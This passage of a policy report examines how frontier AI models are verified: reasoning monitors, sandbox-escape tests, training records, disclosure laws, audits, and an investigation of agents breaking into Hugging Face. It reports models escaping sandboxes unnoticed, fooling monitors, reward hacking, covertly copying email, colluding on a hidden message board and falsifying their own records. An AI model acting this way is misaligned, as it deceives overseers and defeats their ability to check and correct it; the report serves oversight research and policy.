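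Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. OpenAI tests this by telling them to solve a problem while changing their reasoning in some way, such as avoiding a certain word. In *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, Shivam reported in March 2026 that 13 models managed this in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases. GPT-6 Astra later managed it in 60.9 percent of cases when its reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long. These models were following instructions, so the figures measure ability, not how often models do this unprompted. AISI found that recent models still struggle to leave something out over tens of thousands of words.

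Without the reasoning, a monitor has to judge actions alone. AISI tested this by telling models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards turned off, so customers would probably see lower figures. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

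Access to a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. In one of AISI's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51 percent when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. The monitor may have accepted a plausible excuse, particularly since the two models are closely related and may share blind spots.

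This conflicts with the OpenAI paper's general finding, but a verifier could run one monitor on the actions and another on the actions and reasoning together, and investigate whenever either raised an alarm. This would catch at least as much as the better monitor alone, but with more false alarms. The verifier should also use monitors from a different developer. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

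### What training records add

Recomputation can confirm that a training record is genuine. The same record can also help explain behaviour, because it shows what the training rewarded.

When developers reward a model for completing tasks, a badly designed task can reward cheating. In February 2026 Anthropic's researchers discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after they found unwanted behaviour, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*. A later internal review flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the training environments in use, including chances to cheat and badly set-up tasks. An inspector would have struggled to find these faults from the finished weights alone, but with the training records could test the tasks directly and ask what the developer did about the bad ones.

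A verifier can use checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, to find when a behaviour appeared. Suppose a model has 1,000 checkpoints, and the behaviour is absent from the first but present in the last. The verifier tests the middle checkpoint to see which half of training produced the behaviour, then the middle of that half, and so on. If the behaviour never disappeared after it first appeared, about ten rounds of tests will narrow its start to the interval between two neighbouring checkpoints. The verifier can then examine only the data and rewards used in that interval.

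Older checkpoints may also be easier to test, because a copy from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests could better show what the model knows. But the example rule has a weakness. A model can gain abilities late in training, so the earlier version might legitimately pass every test and the finished model might not.

The main limit is that a verifier can search the checkpoints only for behaviour it already suspects, and even then it may not find the cause. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. OpenAI had all the training records and knew exactly what the agent had done. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but said it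 was uncertain. Foreign inspectors on a short visit would be unlikely to have more success in finding the cause.

### What an inspectorate could certify

With full access to a model and its records, a verifier could check some properties now, some only in part, and others not at all.

| Property | Can a verifier check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model got a certain score on an agreed test | Yes | The verifier can repeat the test on the same weights |
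| The model has a dangerous ability | Yes, if a test brings it out | One clear success is enough |
| The software around the model keeps a precise rule | Often | Proofs can cover every input |
| The model seldom fails in ordinary use | Partly | The tests must resemble real use, and rare failures escape them |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Partly | It may sandbag, or a better tester might succeed |
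| The model has no hidden objective | Partly | Audits have found some, but a clean audit proves little |
| The written reasoning is a reliable guide to the model's actions | Partly, and less than before | Models can do more without writing it down |
| The model has no backdoor | No | Some backdoors are provably beyond detection |
| The model will never do a certain harmful thing | No | Nobody can test every input or write the rule as a formula |

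Negotiators would do best to write rules about the properties near the top. An inspector could certify that a model with certain weights failed no more than a stated number of 10,000 tests, chosen at random from a pool the developer had not seen. The inspector cannot certify that the model is "safe". The parties would still have to agree on what belongs in the pool and replace the tests as models changed.

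## What must AI companies disclose, and who checks it?

An inspector who has a model's weights can confirm a test score by running the test again. Most laws on frontier AI give regulators much less access. They require developers to publish a safety policy and report certain facts, and regulators mostly accept what developers report without checking it.

Suppose the developer in the example rule publishes a policy of testing every new model for dangerous knowledge of biology. Outsiders learn what the developer intends to do, but not whether it does it. If the developer then reports to a regulator that its latest model gave dangerous answers to 12 of 10,000 questions, the regulator has a specific number but still has to trust the developer. The regulator can verify the number only if it has the power to access the model and ask the questions again.

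### What the main laws require

The table compares the rules in the EU, California, New York and China. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who it covers | Deadline for reporting incidents | What the regulator can examine | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for those posing systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Documents, and the model itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
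| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | What the developer publishes or files | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | What the developer publishes or files | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
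| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Public services, with filing for those that could sway public opinion | No fixed deadline for reporting illegal content | Training data and algorithms | Warnings, suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

The EU gives its regulator the clearest power to check a frontier model. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documents about it and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents.

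The European Commission's AI Office oversees these rules, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. If those are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model through a remote connection or other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined. Neither article mentions visits to a company's premises, so the AI Office can verify claims about a model without being an inspectorate.

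California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves much more to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. Before it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments. Every three months it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. That summary is confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish the documents, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, according to National Law Review.

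*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this approach as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government to verify what they claim. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification, and it gives neither the emergency office nor the attorney general a right to run a developer's model. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, lawmakers added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but later removed it, so a developer now has to disclose only whether it used one. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider having an independent organisation verify companies' frameworks and reports. SB 53 does not yet require such verification.

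New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act follows California's law closely but creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will have to register with this office and pay fees towards its work, and it can issue regulations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*. New York could therefore tighten some requirements without passing another law. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that the office must also give the public a way to report incidents. But lawmakers dropped mandatory outside evaluation in New York too, after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

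China's Interim Measures of 2023 regulate AI services offered to the public. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. If officials inspect the service, the provider must explain where its training data came from and how the algorithm works, and give them technical help. Under a national standard, providers should test their models on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers should be acceptable. These rules give officials real powers to check, but the tests deal largely with illegal or politically unwelcome content, so a good result would reveal little about whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon.

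The penalties for a large company vary widely. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or about ten minutes of that developer's revenue. In New York, failing to file a disclosure costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The state fines could worry a small developer, but a large one would probably care more about the publicity.

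### What counts as an incident?

Reporting deadlines matter only for events that the law defines as incidents. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. SB 53 probably did not require a report. Most of the act's "critical safety incidents" involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that results in death or injury. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but a break-in at another company does not clearly fit that description. In his September order, Newsom asked the experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like this one to the definition.

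Federal drafts also have gaps. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, did not require an incident to involve actual harm, but it left out deception by the model, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" that involve systems companies offer to others. The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

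Companies also have some control over when the reporting period begins. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, and California's 15 days run from when it discovers one. Mondaq's guide advises company lawyers to write their own definition of "discover" because the California act doesn't define it. A company that investigated for three weeks before determining that an incident occurred could still meet New York's deadline. A regulator with access to the company's logs could check whether the delay was reasonable, but one that sees only the report would have to accept the date on it.

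### What companies publish in practice

There is little evidence about SB 53 itself. The reports to the emergency office are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

Broader surveys suggest that companies disclose much less when nobody requires them to. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Developers revealed least about their training data, training compute and how people used their models, which are some of the first things a verifier would need to know.

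Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with at least one release over a year. Providers can satisfy the authorities without publishing their test results, so China's filing system does not explain why some developers publish them and others don't.

Both surveys measure whether a company disclosed something without checking that it was true, so a developer could raise its score on the index by publishing a wrong figure for its training compute. The surveys can still show what companies leave out, which could help regulators decide what to demand.

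### Staff as a check on false statements

When a company says it tested its model thoroughly, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it did, but the engineers who ran the tests can. A legal ban on false statements therefore works much better if staff can safely report them.

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing "covered employees" who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act. Developers must tell staff about these rights and provide an anonymous way to report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to Mondaq's guide, once the employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. The court can then order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. Shifting the burden of proof helps the employee because the company holds most of the records about why it dismissed someone.

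The whistleblower protection covers fewer people than the publicity suggested. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The final act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That group may exclude a contractor, or an engineer who works on training data and notices that a published safety result is false. A company could also shrink the group by giving fewer people formal responsibility for safety.

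The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS. Connecticut has passed a narrower law that focuses on whistleblowers and internal reporting. Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, and that directive also protects contractors and former employees. The EU approach is a better model for a verifier because the people who know most about a false statement may already have left the company.

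Even a well-protected whistleblower can be wrong, because employees can misunderstand what they saw or know only part of a large project. A tip is most useful if the regulator can follow it up by demanding the test records or repeating the test. California's attorney general would generally have to open an investigation or go to court to get the records.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Governments can also force companies to hand over information once they suspect something has gone wrong. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

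The FTC needed no new AI law to investigate AI companies, because it can already investigate unfair and deceptive business practices. This makes published safety policies important, since a company that promises a safeguard in one and does not provide it may be acting deceptively. Investigators can compare the promise with internal emails and test results that no disclosure law would have made public.

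Questions under oath can also change a company's account. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when senators asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang in December about his claim to have counted Megaspeed's chips, he said he had been unaware that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to Congress. The hearing put Huang's explanation on record, where investigators can compare it with the company's documents, but it did not establish how many chips had gone missing.

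California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In a lawsuit, the state can seek internal records and question witnesses, and OpenAI can challenge the evidence. If the case goes ahead, the public may learn more about the break-in from it than from a year of routine reports.

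But such an investigation starts only after somebody knows there is something to investigate. Court cases can take years, and the developer may replace the model several times before they end. Subpoenas therefore give companies a reason not to lie in a disclosure, but they are a poor substitute for checking a model before release.

### Three proposals in Congress

The US government tests some frontier models before release, but only with the developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Senator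 Adam Schiff replied that companies had "too much profit motive" to police themselves and that those which put safety first risked falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to replace this system. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

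| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who would test models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Before release | The model must meet government safety standards | The developer must get approval | No binding federal safety standards |

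The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating an inspectorate. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office.

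The act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them. A limit on compute would be much easier to verify than one on capabilities, because evaluators would first have to agree on how to measure capability gains. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others, which would give them a reason to prevent harm even where evaluators missed the danger.

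Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles advanced models. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under a licensing law, developers would at least know in advance what they had to show.

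Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The version introduced in July set its higher tiers by how much a company and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous three years, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. That test could cover a well-funded start-up that California's revenue test would miss. The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. According to Trahan's summary of the revision, published on 19 November, the revised bill would keep state laws that protect people better than the Act would.

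Any of these laws would need enough people to do the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a separate blueprint for federal oversight, argues that a duty to assess models is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. This favours the SAFE approach if the government can pay enough to recruit people who can judge the models.

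The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would fall about 32-fold over those 18 months.

None of the three proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican backer, is still a discussion draft. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation and could veto a bill. Anthropic has also proposed its own draft to lawmakers, which would let a federal judge halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

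### Is disclosure a good place to start?

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early could lock in bad policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets the state collect evidence in the meantime. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes a similar case, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Disclosure also has a political argument in its favor, since CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law.

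These are good reasons to begin with disclosure, but they hold only if the evidence is reliable and reaches the people who write the next law. SB 53 keeps much of the evidence confidential, and its definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found that the law matched them only partly or vaguely.

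The more serious objection is that these laws can reward vague promises. One developer might promise "appropriate testing" before release, while another promises to ask its model 10,000 questions and hold it back if more than 20 of the answers are dangerous. If both then release models that gave 30 dangerous answers, the second developer has broken its promise and may have to answer for it in court, while the first can say that it did what it considered appropriate. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both to write the vaguer policy.

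A regulator can reduce this problem by deciding what a policy must contain, such as the number of tests, how the developer chooses them and what result would stop a release. California is considering a similar change. On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These remain recommendations, and California's lawmakers have removed a requirement for outside evaluation once before.

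## What can outside auditors establish?

Few laws require outside evaluation of AI models, but leading developers have begun to invite auditors. An audit is an independent judgement of whether something meets a stated standard. Finding that a model gives 12 dangerous answers to 10,000 questions is a measurement. It becomes an audit when an outsider compares the result with a limit, such as 20 dangerous answers, and reports whether the model passed.

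Auditors can assess a model, a company's safety practices or an incident, but a good result for one is weak evidence about the others, because a careless company can release a harmless model and accidents can happen despite good safety practices.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, their tests covered deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's own argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research, then updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

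### What each kind of access can support

Casper, Ezell and colleagues objected in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that most auditors of leading models could only send queries and read the answers. An auditor with the weights can attack the model more effectively, study its internal calculations and train it further. An auditor with the code, data and documents can examine how the developer built the model and design more targeted tests.

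| What the auditor can use | A claim it could support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model answered 10 percent of these questions wrongly | Why it did so, and whether it can do more than it showed |
| The model's full reasoning, and the ability to fine-tune it | The model still failed a test of dangerous knowledge after extra training on the subject | Whether better training would have succeeded |
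| Weights | The auditor repeated the developer's test on its own machines and got the same score | How the model responds to other inputs |
| Documents, logs and staff | The company ran the tests it had promised before release | Whether anyone left something out of the records |

An auditor needs both the company's documents and the ability to run the model. Without the documents, an auditor cannot tell whether the company tested the model before release, even with access to the weights. An auditor who cannot run the model has to trust the company's scores. Weights are the hardest to share because they can leak, although protected hardware can run a test without showing them to the tester.

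*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that for an audit to be informative, the auditor must at least be able to query the model. Queries give concrete evidence about the actual system, are easy to repeat, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also maintains that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor and the public are using the same system.

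### The chatbot election test

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions that voters ask. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In one case NPR saw, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

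Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. Researchers like developer interfaces because they let a program send thousands of identical questions, but ordinary voters use the website or app. The nonprofit answered that it had compared the two in a separate internal study and found similar results.

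The testers could establish from queries alone that Claude gave wrong answers, but they could not see which safeguards were running at the time. An auditor with Anthropic's configuration records could have quickly determined which ones were. Without such records, the best approach is to test the product people use, even if that means asking fewer questions. Results can also go out of date quickly. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so the October error rate may not describe the November product.

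### Grading the auditor's confidence

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The higher the level, the more confident auditors are in their conclusions.

At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks on one AI system. They can query several versions of the model under different settings and see a limited amount of non-public information about it. The second level takes months at least and also covers the company's practices. Auditors get partial access to the internals of important systems and can test the model with all safeguards switched off. They also read internal safety documents, sample the training and testing logs, and interview staff from several departments.

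The second level includes records of how the company divided its computing power among projects. These could reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned, but only if they are complete. An inspectorate could check them against chip counts and power readings, which company auditors do not normally collect.

A grade would also make it harder for a company to advertise a two-week test as though it were a full audit.

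### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

The fullest outside account of an AI incident so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the break-in at Hugging Face that July. It was an investigation and not strictly an audit, because METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to answer instead of a standard to apply. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, up from the two days originally planned.

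OpenAI gave them:

- about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, with their full reasoning
- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of its models to analyse the material, worth about $400,000

The team could not query the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. The team also had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems directly.

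METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on a message board of their own, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had received tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. Their main aim at Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could fool it. The Redwood researcher's own summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Testing OpenAI's public products would not have revealed any of this.

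METR also checked whether its data were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which each was written. From this it estimated that it had the transcripts of the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, although many of those transcripts had small gaps. The check could not reveal agents that had communicated only through other channels, which METR thinks carried a small minority of the messages.

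The agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Like auditors of a company's books, auditors of AI agents have to worry about dishonest managers, but they also have to consider whether the agents have altered the evidence.

There was also too much material for the team to read in full. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 3 million, one person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need nearly 100 working years to read them all. The team had AI agents do most of the reading, using a model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents involved. These assistants missed data and tended to accept the rogue agents' excuses. METR saw no sign that the assistants lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

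OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, so METR could not examine the agents' later compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks that later part was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. METR also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. A regulator would need answers to all three to decide whether OpenAI could safely resume such experiments.

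### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The terms that followed were quite different.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company equipment, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published the most detail about its terms.

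| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims, for particular models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it cannot practically provide, or that would endanger security or trade secrets |
| Contact with staff | The company encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
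| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto on findings | Yes, in two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions; Apollo can explain the effect |

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe the Anthropic terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's, as does Apollo's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. It can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

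Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess claims that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal such behaviour. One clear case would disprove the claim about internal use, but finding none would not prove it.

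The rule on conversations could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from missing test logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships over time, but its current terms clearly let assessors see less than an employee could.

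METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the stronger of the two, but Anthropic plans three tiers of access and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Even METR is not told the model architecture, which leaves an important gap in its access, because the architecture affects how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

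### Lessons from banks and accountants

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot make them leave. METR has no such right, but it can make its findings public, whereas bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential by law.

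Resident examiners have failed even with those powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully grasped the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. An AI auditor with excellent access could also fail to get problems fixed if nobody has to act on its reports.

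Financial auditors have had different problems. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, much of it consulting. The total was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a huge client for the Houston office that handled it. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded with a law that barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors.

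Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, has a similarly mixed role. It will study what happens inside models during training and publish its findings, but it will also help with debugging, and OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing, and a regulator should probably not accept it as an independent judgement.

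An auditor should get a bank balance from the bank, not from the client. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of cash in its accounts probably did not exist, although the accounting firm EY had approved those accounts for years. Auditors of AI systems can rarely go to an outside source, because most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. METR did have one in August. Hugging Face had published its own timeline of the attack, which supported OpenAI's date for when it ended.

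### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was the first firm it named as an embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In a pool, every developer would pay into a common fund and someone other than the developers would hire the auditors, so an auditor would not lose its next fee by writing a harsh report.

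METR's standard policy is to take no payment for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of the models. It still depends on companies for access. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions in drafting and redacting the report, though METR stands by its conclusions. Funding reform alone would not remove this pressure, because auditors also need assurance that they will be given access again whatever they write.

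Companies also choose who examines them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators. Instead of letting companies choose, a regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer.

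### Too few auditors and no settled standards

The list of auditors would be short at first. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it keeps its Anthropic team separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The companies have discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. That would protect trade secrets, but the few evaluators in the profession could then cover fewer laboratories.

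Six outside auditors can answer a few narrow questions about a frontier AI lab well, provided that they choose the questions, but they cannot audit the whole company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell said of METR's team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

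Anthropic's lower tiers could help train more auditors, because a new firm can start with a small job and earn wider access. But the company being examined decides which firms get that access.

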